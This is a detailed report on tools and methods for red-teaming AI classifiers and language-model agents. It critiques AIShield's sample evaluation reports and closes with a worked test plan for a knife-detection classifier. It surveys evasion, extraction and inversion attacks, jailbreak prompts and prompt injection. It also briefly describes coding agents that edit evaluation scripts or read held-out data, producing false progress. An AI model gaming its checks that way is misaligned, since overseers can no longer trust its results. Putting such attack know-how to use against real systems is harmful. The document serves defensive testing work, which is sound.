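The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a Python library from IBM Research. According to AppSec Santa, a website about security tools, it includes more than 55 attacks, and version 1.20.1 was released in July 2025. ART's documentation lists evasion attacks such as PGD, AutoAttack and Square Attack, but none that uses a trained perturbation generator or searches inside an image generator. ART does use GANs for defence. DefenseGAN, for example, replaces each incoming image with the closest one that a GAN can produce, which is meant to remove any perturbation.

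TransferAttack, the code library that Wang and colleagues released with their benchmark, does include generative attacks. Their February 2026 paper lists DiffAttack, LTP, CDTP, GE-AdvGAN and two weaker ones, ADA and FAP, whose average success rates of 44.1% and 42.9% are only slightly better than that of the gradient-based MI-FGSM. Against the defence HGD, ADA succeeded on 1.4% of images and CDTP on 94.8%. A buyer should therefore ask which generators a tool runs, not just whether it includes generative attacks. TransferAttack covers only transfer attacks, so it does not test model extraction or attacks that learn from the target's answers.

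### Commercial tests for classifiers

Dreadnode's *Traditional ML Red Teaming* lists 25 attacks that need only the target's outputs: 11 for evasion, six for extraction, six for membership inference and two for model inversion. None uses a trained perturbation generator. BAE is the closest to a generative attack. The original version uses a language model to suggest replacement words, but Dreadnode describes its own version only as using "replace and insert operations". The extraction attacks select their queries from a pool of inputs the tester supplies, so they are not data-free.

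Dreadnode's two inversion attacks search for an input that raises the target model's confidence in a class, without using an image generator. Dreadnode judges their success by that same confidence, which does not measure whether the result resembles the training data. A tester can supply reference inputs to get a separate similarity score.

Dreadnode's findings contain much of what someone would need to check a result. An evasion finding gives the size of the change, the number of queries and a curve plotting one against the other. The tester can set the random seed, and the platform saves the first 20 steps of each attack and every tenth step after that.

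Mindgard, another commercial platform, describes its image evasion tests in an undated overview. The attacks change specific pixels or apply "pre-defined or computed patterns". A computed pattern could come from PGD or from a trained generator, but Mindgard mentions neither in the overview.

### AIShield's evasion reports

AIShield, a platform from Bosch, publishes sample reports that show what a customer receives. Those on evasion and extraction are all titled *Vulnerability Analysis*. Two of them, one on an image classifier (20 March 2024) and one on a tabular classifier (5 August 2024), give the attack's success rate at six perturbation budgets.

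| Epsilon | Image classifier | Tabular classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 76% |
| 0.4 | 63% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 82% |

The image report names more than 30 attack methods, nearly all of which are also in ART. They include gradient-based attacks, query-based attacks and patches, but no generator-based attack. AIShield also lists unspecified proprietary methods, which could include a generator-based attack. AIShield does not state which methods it ran or how well each worked.

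### What an epsilon of 0.5 means

The image report gives neither the measure of distance nor the range of pixel values, and the meaning of 0.5 depends on both.

If pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the limit applies to each pixel separately, an attacker can move every pixel to 0.5 and turn every image into the same grey square. A classifier has to give all these squares the same label, so it cannot be expected to resist attacks under this limit. With ten equally common classes, as in the digit example in AIShield's *Image Classification*, that label would be wrong 90% of the time. The reported success rate is only 72%, so on this reading AIShield's attacks did worse than turning every image grey would have done.

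If epsilon instead limits the $\ell_2$ norm, 0.5 allows only a small change. Spread evenly over a 28-by-28-pixel digit, it changes each pixel by about 0.018, which most people would not notice. A 72% success rate would then indicate a serious weakness. If pixels run from 0 to 255 and the limit applies to each pixel, 0.5 is less than one step of brightness.

The tabular report contains a clue to the measure AIShield used there. It prints four altered records, with the change in each of their 18 features, and the $\ell_2$ size of a change is

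$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2+\dots+\delta_{18}^2}$$

For the examples labelled 10%, 20% and 30% attack strength, this comes to 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. For the example labelled 50%, it comes to 0.34, which is within its budget. AIShield therefore seems to have used the $\ell_2$ norm for the tabular model, but it may have used a different norm for images.

### Why the maximum is a poor basis for a grade

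The first page of each report shows the highest success rate next to the alert "Critical". A larger budget gives an attacker more options, so the highest rate nearly always comes from the largest budget tested. If AIShield had tested budgets only up to 0.1, the first page would have shown 4% for the image classifier instead of 72%. A much weaker model that failed 72% of the time at a budget of 0.05, and no more often at larger budgets, would also show 72%.

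*Evaluation Metrics*, part of the documentation for HEART, another testing library, recommends reporting an attack's effect as a function of effort, such as perturbation size or number of queries. AIShield's table does this for perturbation size, but a manager who reads only the first page will not see it. The reports also do not explain what makes a result "Critical". AIShield's *Vulnerability Report*, which describes the parts of these reports, mentions only two alert levels, low and high.

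### Figures that do not fit together

The image report gives the classifier's accuracy on adversarial images as 0.52%. If the attack succeeds at most 72% of the time, accuracy should be about 28% or higher. The tabular report has the same problem. Its highest success rate is 82%, but it gives an accuracy of zero on adversarial records. AIShield may have calculated these accuracies using only the attacks that worked, which would guarantee a figure near zero.

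The same part of each report gives accuracy on mixtures of original and adversarial data. In the tabular report, the model's accuracy is 57.25% on a mixture with 80% original records. The model is right on 98% of original records, so those records alone should contribute about 78 percentage points. Either the proportions or the accuracies must be wrong.

It is also unclear which model AIShield attacked. Both reports put the success rates under the heading "Strength Vs Efficacy on Extracted Model", and an extracted model is a copy of the customer's model. The heading may be left over from a template for extraction reports. If it is accurate, the 72% success rate was measured on the copy, and the rate on the customer's own model could be much lower.

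The tabular report also suggests that AIShield uses a surrogate. The target model is XGBoost, which consists of decision trees and has no useful gradient that PGD could use. AIShield still lists PGD and FGSM among its black-box methods for this kind of model. To use them, it would need a different model that has gradients.

Some of the altered records could not exist. One attack changes the value for "job" from 0.818 to 0.846. The first number is 9/11, so AIShield probably numbered 12 types of job from 0 to 11 and divided by 11. The altered value would then be job type 9.3, which doesn't exist. The same attack changes "euribor3m", apparently a market interest rate, which no bank customer could control. Limiting the attack to real categories and to features that an attacker can change would probably lower the 82% success rate.

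### AIShield's extraction reports

AIShield's sample extraction reports use a different measure for each type of model. For image segmentation, where the model marks the area an object covers, the measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and correct regions divided by the total area they cover. For forecasting, it is root mean square error (RMSE), where lower is better. These two reports, and a third on text classification, each give two different values for the main result.

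| Target | Access | Queries | Result in the summary box | Result in the text | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image segmentation | Grey-box | 500 | Relative IoU of 58% | 28% | Low |
| Forecasting | Black-box | 50,000 | Relative RMSE of 0.05 | 0.0439 | Critical |
| Text classification | Grey-box | 20,000 | Relative accuracy of 73% | 74% | Critical |

AIShield's *Vulnerability Analysis* (2024) of the segmentation model defines relative IoU as the copy's score divided by the original's. The original scored 77% and the copy 58%, so the relative IoU is about 75%. The 58% in the summary is the copy's own score, and the report does not explain the 28%. The choice of figure could affect the alert. AIShield's *Vulnerability Analysis* (2024) of the text classifier rated a relative accuracy of 73% "Critical", while the segmentation copy received "Low" and a recommendation that no defence was needed.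 IoU and accuracy are different measures, but a buyer would need to know how AIShield turns each into an alert.

AIShield's *Vulnerability Analysis* (2024) of the forecasting model gives an RMSE of 0.01 for the original and 0.05 for the copy, so the copy's errors are roughly five times as large. It is unclear whether 0.05 is a good result, because the report doesn't give the scale of the data or a simple baseline, such as a forecast that repeats the last value. The original took 569 milliseconds to make its predictions. If that is the time for one query, 50,000 sequential queries would take about eight hours, so a modest limit on calls would make this attack much slower.

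Both reports list data-free extraction, in which a generator makes the queries, as a black-box method. It was therefore not available for the segmentation test, which was grey-box. The forecasting test was black-box and could have used it, but the report does not name the method used. AIShield probably used something else, because the copy of the forecasting model consists of decision trees, whereas attacks such as DFME train a neural network as the copy. The black-box and grey-box lists also both include "Extraction through Synthetic Attack vectors", which might involve a generator, but AIShield does not define it.

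### What a buyer could not reproduce

A buyer with only the public samples could not repeat the tests or check the main results. The missing details include:

- the methods AIShield ran, with their settings and random seeds
- the success rate of each method
- the measure of distance and the range of input values
- the number of queries per input in the evasion tests
- whether the evasion success rates apply to the customer's model or to a copy
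- the rule that turns a result into an alert

The access labels are also hard to interpret. AIShield's *Text Classification* defines a black-box test as using no information about the model or data and a grey-box test as using some of the data, while Vassilev and colleagues use "grey-box" for partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture. Customers can upload the entire model, according to AIShield's *Image Classification*, so the platform may hold the weights even during a black-box test.

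The reports' references to security standards can also mislead. AIShield links both the segmentation and forecasting reports to a standard category for model inversion, but the reports list only extraction methods. An auditor who relied on the category could conclude that the models were tested for inversion.

The segmentation report includes a checksum for verifying that nobody has altered it. The value given is the checksum of an empty file, so it cannot verify the report.

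AIShield's *Artifacts* says that paying customers receive randomly selected attack samples along with the report. Running these on their own model would confirm that the samples work but would not reproduce the report's success rate. Customers may also get a defence model that detects attacks. AIShield's *Defense Analysis* (2024), the companion to the image report, gives this detector an accuracy of 99%. Without knowing which attacks that figure covers, a buyer cannot assume the detector would catch the output of a trained generator.

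The newest of these samples are from August 2024, and AIShield may have improved its reports since. On its product page *ML Red Teaming*, AIShield promises "advanced attack simulations" and a 90% reduction in critical vulnerabilities but names no attack methods. AIShield also sells a model scanner, which looks for problems such as malicious code and exposed passwords, so a clean scan is not evidence that a model resists adversarial examples.

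### Tools for language models and agents

Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares 16 tools as of 9 November 2026. The table shows four of the open-source ones.

| Tool | Owner | Latest release | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | 0.125.1, 25 October 2026 | Testing applications each time their code changes |
| garak | NVIDIA | 0.17.1, 16 October 2026 | Scanning a model for jailbreaks, prompt injection and data leaks |
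| PyRIT | Microsoft | 1.1.0, 4 September 2026 | Scripting attacks that take several turns |
| A.I.G | Tencent | 4.6.9, 5 November 2026 | Testing agents and the software around them |

The comparison does not explain how these tools produce their prompts. A tool that supports several turns may send a fixed series of messages or have an attacker model respond to each reply. Agent Security Index recommends checking five features, including support for indirect prompt injection and for several turns, but none of the five concerns the attacker model. This omission is important because Panfilov and colleagues found that the measured success rate of attacks on a target depends heavily on how capable the attacker is.

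Commercial descriptions can be just as unclear. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming* refers to two types of report, Attack Library and Agent Scan. "Attack Library" suggests a stored set of prompts, but "Agent Scan" could refer to an agent that carries out the attack or to an agent under test. According to Agent Security Index, Dreadnode offers more than 70 attack strategies and 600 ways to transform a prompt, but these totals do not show how many prompts a language model writes.

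Palo Alto Networks' *New Features* (2026) describes an April update that adds an identifier to every request the testing tool sends. The target's owner can then separate test traffic from real users' traffic and count the test queries independently.

Pricing can also limit what a tester learns. Promptfoo's free edition allows up to 10,000 probes a month. If each attempt counts as one probe and a tester makes 100 attempts per goal, that allowance covers only 100 goals. Of the six commercial platforms in the comparison, only Enkrypt AI publishes its prices. Its plans range from free to $1,499 a month, with custom contracts beyond that.

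### Changes of ownership

Larger companies are acquiring the makers of many of these tools. Agent Security Index reports that Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI, that Zscaler announced its purchase of SPLX in November 2025, and that Anaconda announced its purchase of Enkrypt AI in August 2026. CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode on 3 November 2026, but the deal had not closed as of 9 November.

OpenAI owns Promptfoo, a tool that its customers may use to compare its models with competitors' models. Promptfoo's code is open source, so a buyer can inspect the tests and keep using a fixed version. The new owner of a closed service could change the attacks between two assessments, so a lower attack success rate might reflect a weaker test rather than a safer model.

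### Coverage by attack family

In the table, "listed" means the documentation names an attack of that kind. "Not listed" means the documentation has a relevant list of attacks but none of that kind is on it, and "not stated" means it gives too little detail to tell. The AIShield column covers the 2024 samples, the Dreadnode column covers its page on classifiers, and the Mindgard column covers its overview of image evasion. The last column relies on the comparison by Agent Security Index, so the tools' own manuals may cover points marked "not stated" there.

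| Attack family | ART | TransferAttack | AIShield | Dreadnode | Mindgard | Promptfoo, garak and PyRIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based evasion | Listed | Listed, using surrogates | Listed | Not listed | Not stated | Outside their main use |
| Query-based evasion | Listed | Outside its scope | Listed | Listed | Not stated | Outside their main use |
| Trained perturbation generator | Not listed | Listed | Not listed, but proprietary methods not stated | Not listed | Not stated | Outside their main use |
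| Search inside an image generator | Not listed | Listed (DiffAttack) | Not listed, but proprietary methods not stated | Not listed | Not stated | Outside their main use |
| Data-free extraction | Not stated | Outside its scope | Listed for black-box tests, but use not stated | Not listed | Not stated | Outside their main use |
| Inversion with an image generator | Not stated | Outside its scope | Not listed | Not listed; inversion without a generator is | Not stated | Outside their main use |
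| Prompts written by a language model | Not listed | Outside its scope | Not stated; sold as a separate product | Outside this page's scope | Outside this page's scope | Not stated |
| Attack programs written by a coding agent | Not listed | Not listed | Not stated | Not listed; an agent can run the listed attacks | Not stated | Not stated |

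## What a platform needs in order to cover generative attacks

To run PGD, a platform needs a copy of the target, some labelled inputs and a few settings. A generative attack also needs a second model, which someone has to choose or train, then store and eventually replace. Other requirements depend on how each attack works.

### What each kind of attack requires

To train a perturbation generator, a platform needs data that resembles the customer's inputs, a separate set of inputs for the final test, and enough compute for several training runs, because results can differ widely between runs. The platform should give each generator a version number and store it with its settings, random seed, training data and the exact version of the model it was trained to fool.

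The model version matters because a generator can learn weaknesses specific to one set of weights, as one of Baluja and Fischer's attack networks did. When a customer retrains a model, the old generator may fail even if the new model is no safer. The platform should retrain the generator against the new model before it reports an improvement. This takes a lot of time when models are updated often. Retraining all of Awad and colleagues' Tricker networks every month, for example, would take about 560 hours a year.

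Latent search needs a generative model that can produce the customer's kind of data. A face generator can't produce X-rays, and a general image generator may produce X-rays that radiologists would reject. The platform can adapt a general model using the customer's images. Before any attack, it should have the generator reproduce ordinary images and check that people and the target model still label them correctly. Otherwise, the target's errors during the attack may come from poorly generated images. For X-rays, this check takes radiologists' time as well as computing time.

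For query attacks, a platform needs to count queries and have an agreed limit on them. It should count them where they leave for the target, because a counter inside the attack program can miss retries, and a coding agent could change it. The customer also has to decide whether the service's normal rate limits apply to the test account. If they do, the test measures the service that a real attacker would face rather than the model alone.

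MITRE ATLAS (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, recommends separate query limits for each user, access key and customer. It notes that these limits may not stop attacks that need few queries or run on an offline copy of the model. It also describes resellers that spread traffic across many accounts, so a per-account limit does not cap an attacker's total queries.

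A platform that uses language models to write attack prompts needs a judge whose error rates it has measured on the target's own replies. It also needs a measure of coverage, because an attacker trained only to succeed tends to repeat itself. The platform could divide its tests by type of harm and by the route the prompt takes, such as a chat message, a document or a web page. Ten types of harm and three routes make 30 combinations, so 3,000 attempts would allow 100 for each. If the attacker uses 2,900 attempts on one combination, it may never try some of the others, and the report should mark those as untested rather than passed.

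Coding agents that write attacks need isolation and a fixed budget. MITRE ATLAS recommends running agents in products in a sandbox with limited network access and computing resources, rebuilt from a clean copy before each run, and the same precautions suit agents that write attacks. An agent should not be able to change the evaluation script, read the final test inputs, or reach other agents' files, any of which could produce false progress like that seen in the Claudini runs. The budget should limit tokens, computing time and queries. A separate program should test the finished attack.

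### What has to stay alongside them

If the customer provides the target's weights, the platform should run strong gradient-based tests such as AutoAttack before it trains a generator. These tests need no training, and a generator rarely beats them within the same perturbation budget. The platform should also run attacks that use no gradients, such as Square Attack, because the target's gradients may be misleading.

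A fixed catalogue of published attacks is used to compare releases of the target model, so its code, settings and surrogate weights must stay the same. If an assessment measures a 40% attack success rate on one release and 50% on the next, but uses a newer generator the second time, the increase could come from a weaker model or a stronger generator.

Running both generators on both releases separates the two explanations:

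| | Old generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| Old release | 40% | 60% |
| New release | 25% | 50% |

In this example the new release is more resistant to both generators, although the headline rate rose from 40% to 50%. The platform can make this comparison only if it has kept the old generator and the customer has kept the old release.

### What the report should contain

A reader needs enough information to repeat the attack and judge who could carry it out. AIShield's public samples leave out several of the items below.

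| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Access | Whether the tester had weights, scores, labels or details of the defence, with separate entries for training the attack and using it |
| Budget | The measure of distance, the range of input values, the limit and the largest change actually made, plus limits on queries and computing |
| Surrogate | Its exact weights and training data, and whether it learned from the target's answers |
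| Generator version | Its weights, settings and seed, or the name and version of a hosted model and the instructions it received |
| Attempts | The number of inputs or goals, the attempts at each, the attacker's refusals and the rule for counting a success |
| Judge error | The judge's false alarms and misses on human-labelled results from the same target and attack |
| Confidence interval | The interval for the success rate, and the results of each training run |
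| Reproducible samples | Randomly chosen successes and failures, in the file format the target received, with the target's outputs |
| Severity | The attacker, what they need, what they gain, and which existing safeguards would get in their way |

The platform should base severity on how many attempts an attacker can make and what access the attack requires, as well as on its success rate. If an attack succeeds on 5% of photographs, a seller who can upload 20 different photographs has about a 64% chance of getting at least one past the classifier, assuming the attempts are independent. That may be serious if the seller needs only one success. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time may matter less if it needs the model's weights and only two employees can access them.

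ATLAS labels techniques by maturity, which can help in rating severity. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) describes the label as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. The lowest level, "Feasible", means the technique has worked in research, while "Demonstrated" and "Realized" require stronger evidence. In the 2026 catalogue, transferring an attack from a surrogate is "Demonstrated", and changing an input by hand is "Realized". The label covers the technique in general, so an attack labelled "Feasible" may still be easy to carry out against a particular customer.

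### Permission, data and stored attacks

Before testing starts, the customer and the tester should agree on written rules. MITRE ATLAS lists what the rules should cover, including the systems, accounts, data and techniques the tester may use, the test period, resource limits, the handling of evidence and the conditions for stopping. If another company hosts the model, that company may also have to give permission. The provider of the attacking model may restrict the use of that model to write attacks.

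The platform should handle models trained during an assessment as carefully as it handles the customer's data. An image generator adapted to private photographs may reproduce some of them. A surrogate trained on the target's answers is a partial copy of the customer's product, and a perturbation generator contains information about the target's weaknesses. The contract should state who owns these models, when the platform will delete them, and whether it may use them for other customers.

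Successful attacks can remain usable until the customer fixes the target, and some will work on other models. The assessment report can identify each attack by a number, while the input stays in encrypted storage that logs everyone who opens it. Trained attacker models need tighter control than single prompts because they can produce new attacks indefinitely.

Some test outputs can be illegal to hold even with the customer's consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) discusses legitimate red-teaming of AI systems for child sexual abuse material in connection with defences under national law. A tester therefore needs legal advice before generating or storing any such material.

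MITRE ATLAS advises removing test accounts, altered data and persistent instructions after the test. Clean-up is especially important after indirect prompt injection, because an agent might read a forgotten test document months later.

A retest after a fix should have four parts:

1. Send the saved successful inputs again.
2. Run the same attack on new inputs.
3. Let the attack adapt to the fix, by retraining the generator or giving the attacker model new replies to learn from.
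4. Check that the target still works on ordinary inputs.

A fix can pass the first part by blocking only the saved examples, and the second because the old generator no longer suits the target. The third part is the fairest test of whether the weakness remains. MITRE ATLAS similarly advises testing input-cleaning defences against attackers who account for the cleaning. The fourth part catches a classifier that blocks every attack by rejecting everything. Confirmed failures can then become regression tests that the customer runs automatically on each new release.

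### What MITRE ATLAS asks for

In July 2026, MITRE ATLAS added an entry recommending that organisations set up an AI red team. The entry divides the work into planning, carrying out the tests, and assessing and reporting the results. It recommends that testers define the attacker's goals, access and resources, and rank threats by likelihood and severity. Testers should record unsuccessful attacks as well as successful ones, and a platform needs both to calculate success rates.

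The entry also calls for measuring the effect on the model's task, such as the share of prohibited items a classifier misses, and the effect on the whole system, such as the share of those items that appear for sale. The two can differ because a human reviewer might stop some listings that the classifier lets through.

ATLAS names some uses of generative AI by attackers, but it has no separate category for generative attacks on classifiers. Its entry on generative AI gives examples such as deepfakes, phishing and malicious commands. Its entry on jailbreaks comes closer, because it describes algorithms that generate jailbreak prompts at scale. A platform would have to record most generative attacks under broader headings:

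| Attack | Closest ATLAS entry |
|---|---|
| Perturbation generator trained on a surrogate | Black-Box Transfer, AML.T0043.002 |
| Query search inside a generator's latent space | Black-Box Optimization, AML.T0043.001 |
| Extraction with generated queries | Extract AI Model, AML.T0024.002 |
| Prompts written by a language model | LLM Jailbreak, AML.T0054, or LLM Prompt Injection, AML.T0051 |
| Attack program written by a coding agent | Adversarial AI Attacks, AML.T0017.000 |

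An attack that runs PGD on a surrogate model and one that uses a trained generator would both appear as "Black-Box Transfer", so the report needs a separate field for the mechanism. Images made from scratch fit the ATLAS categories even less well, since ATLAS defines adversarial data as modified inputs.

ATLAS is a catalogue and does not run tests, but MITRE (2026) has begun work on code to simulate attacks on AI systems. The first scenarios include prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, and users can choose which model to test.

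### What the OWASP manual asks for

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, released its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* on 20 October 2026. The manual covers eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. Its summary emphasises reproducible findings and measurable outcomes, which is a reason for a platform to keep generator versions, seeds and samples.

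"GenAI" in the title describes the systems under test. The manual covers generative models, the applications built on them, and agents. Its summary doesn't mention attacks that use a generative model, so it doesn't support requiring a platform to run them.

The phases still suit such attacks. During reconnaissance, for example, the tester can find out whether the target returns scores, and during planning the two sides can agree on an attacker model and a budget. During the persistence phase, the tester could check whether a planted instruction stays in an agent's memory, which a test that ends at the first success would miss.

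For an ordinary image classifier, the general approach in OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* fits better. It starts with objectives and an understanding of the system, then moves to threats, attack scenarios, testing and risk assessment. OWASP also publishes criteria for evaluating vendors of red-teaming services and tools.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The systems must also resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data and model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

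Article 15 of the EU AI Act mentions adversarial examples but no method of making them, and it does not exclude generative attacks. It also sets no perturbation budget or passing score. A provider could reasonably argue that a generative test is unnecessary if gradient-based tests cover the realistic threats, but that argument would be weak for a system whose likely attackers can use a ready-made generator.

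*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial causes of changes in a model's output from other causes, such as a shift in the data. Tests with random noise or bad lighting therefore cannot replace tests with adversarial examples.

Article 15 does not apply yet. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendments, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, including some biometric identification systems. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems connected with products covered by Annex I. The amendments give late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

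High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under these rules only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A report that claims compliance should therefore state the system's category, release date, any significant design changes and the test results.

### A worked assessment plan

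Suppose a company sells an image classifier that online marketplaces use to find photographs of prohibited knives. Its API returns a score between 0 and 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as a detection. A dishonest seller could open an account, test photographs of a knife on the API until one scores below 0.5, and upload that one to a marketplace.

The company allows the tester 100,000 queries and 200 card-hours of computing, where one card-hour is one graphics card running for an hour. It doesn't give the tester the weights. An attack succeeds if the score falls below 0.5 while people can still see the knife. No pixel may change by more than 8/255, except in the latent search.

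The tester sends 1,000 knife photographs to the API, randomly picks 500 of those the classifier detects, and uses them to test several kinds of attack.

| Part of the test | Queries | Card-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and two controls | 2,000 | 10 |
| Four literature attacks transferred from surrogates, 500 photographs each | 2,000 | 20 |
| Square Attack, 100 photographs, up to 300 queries each | 30,000 | 0 |
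| Training a surrogate on the target's answers | 20,000 | 20 |
| Perturbation generator, three training runs, 500 photographs each | 1,500 | 50 |
| Query search in the generator's latent space, 100 photographs, up to 300 queries each | 30,000 | 10 |
| Latent search inside an image generator, 500 images | 500 | 50 |
| Transfer attack written by a coding agent, 500 photographs | 500 | 30 |
| Reserve | 13,500 | 10 |
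| Total | 100,000 | 200 |

The two controls are compressed photographs and photographs with random noise of up to 8/255. The ten card-hours in that row are for running the attacks on a classifier with a known weakness. If the attacks fail there too, the attack code is probably faulty.

The query searches receive 60% of the queries because each photograph may need hundreds. The generator and the image search use half of the computing but few queries. The tester can also use the 20,000 queries for the surrogate to test extraction, by measuring how often the surrogate agrees with the target on other photographs. The tester gives the coding agent access to the surrogate but not to the API.

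The plan leaves out data-free extraction with a generator trained from scratch, which needed millions of queries in Truong and colleagues' tests. The report should list this attack as untested. If the company later supplied the weights, AutoAttack would be the next test to run.

If 1,000 queries cost US$1 and a card-hour costs $2, the queries cost $100 and the computing costs $400. Having five people label each of the 500 generated images at five cents a label adds $125. The tester's own time would probably cost much more than all three combined.

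### Stopping rules

The tester sets these rules before seeing any results:

- For each photograph, a query search stops at its first success or after 300 queries.
- Surrogate training uses queries in batches of 5,000. It stops early if a batch raises agreement with the target by less than one percentage point.
- Generator training stops when success on separate validation photographs, measured on the surrogates, no longer improves. The tester uses the same measure to choose which generator the query search will use.
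- The coding agent stops after 50 experiments or 30 card-hours, whichever comes first.
- All testing stops if it slows the service for other customers, exposes private data, or reaches a system outside the agreement. It also stops if the company changes the classifier, because the results would then describe two different models.

The tester needs results on all the chosen photographs to calculate an attack's success rate, so the test continues after an early success. If Square Attack averages 120 queries per photograph, it will use 12,000 queries and leave 18,000. The tester can use these on new photographs under the same limit. Giving extra queries only to the photographs where Square Attack failed would make its success rate impossible to compare with the other query search's.

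The reserve is for resending successful files to confirm the result and for the first retest after a fix. This retest should also include photographs without knives to measure false alarms.

### What each result would allow the tester to conclude

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Compression or random noise often hides the knife | The classifier fails under ordinary changes, so the tester should compare every attack with these controls |
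| The literature attacks often transfer | An attacker may succeed without practising on the API, so a query limit will not solve the problem |
| Only the generator transfers well | The literature attacks missed a weakness, and the generator belongs in future tests |
| Transfer fails but Square Attack succeeds | The attacker needs repeated access to scores, so hiding scores or limiting queries may help, but needs a retest |
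| Latent search succeeds and people see the knives | The seller could use realistic images that a test limited to small changes would leave out |
| Latent search succeeds but people do not see the knives | The images show no valid weakness in the classifier |
| The surrogate agrees closely with the target | About 20,000 queries can produce a useful copy for offline attacks |
| The agent's attack works only on the surrogate | The agent probably fitted its program to the surrogate, and the result shows no weakness in the target |
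| Every attack fails on the target but works on the weak classifier | The target resisted these attacks within this budget, and attacks with its weights remain untested |

If a transfer attack fails on all 500 photographs, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 0.6%. Using three generators does not lower this limit to 0.2%, because the tester used the same 500 photographs each time. For a query search that fails on all 100 photographs, the upper limit is about 3%. These limits apply only to similar photographs and to the attacks and settings that the tester used.

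Testing both query searches on the same 100 photographs makes them easier to compare. Suppose Square Attack succeeds on 40 photographs and the generator's search on 55, including 20 where only the generator's search succeeds, and that only Square Attack succeeds on five. The difference is then 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about nine points. If each search were tested on a separate set of 100 photographs, the margin would be about 14 points, so the evidence of a difference would be much weaker.

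The tester should also report how many photographs succeeded after 1, 10, 100 and 300 queries. If the company limits new accounts to ten queries, the success rate after ten is a better guide to the risk than the rate after 300. The rate after 300 still matters if a seller can easily open 30 accounts.

### When generative tests are not worth their cost

A generative test adds little if a cheaper attack has already broken the model. If AutoAttack succeeds on 95% of inputs at a realistic perturbation budget, or simple compression makes a classifier fail, the customer should fix that weakness before paying for a generator.

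A perturbation generator is also a poor way to save time on a small test. If a customer updates the target every week, the generator may need retraining each time before it has saved as much time as its training took.

For tabular data, the platform may do better with an ordinary search, such as the genetic algorithm that beat the generative models in Dyrmishi and colleagues' credit-data test. Latent search is also hard to justify when no generative model can produce realistic examples of the customer's data, or when experts cannot agree on the correct labels.

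The case for generative tests is much stronger for chatbots and agents. Fixed prompts rarely work against the most resistant models, so a test that uses only fixed prompts may miss weaknesses that an adaptive attacker would find. Still, an internal tool that handles no sensitive data, takes no actions and reads no outside text may not justify weeks of training an attacker model.

A small pilot can settle many borderline cases. Suppose the gradient-based and literature attacks break 60 of 100 inputs. A generator breaks 45, but the other attacks already broke 43 of those. The generator has added only two inputs, at $250 each if the pilot cost $500. That may be worth paying when the system screens luggage for weapons, but probably not when it sorts holiday photographs.
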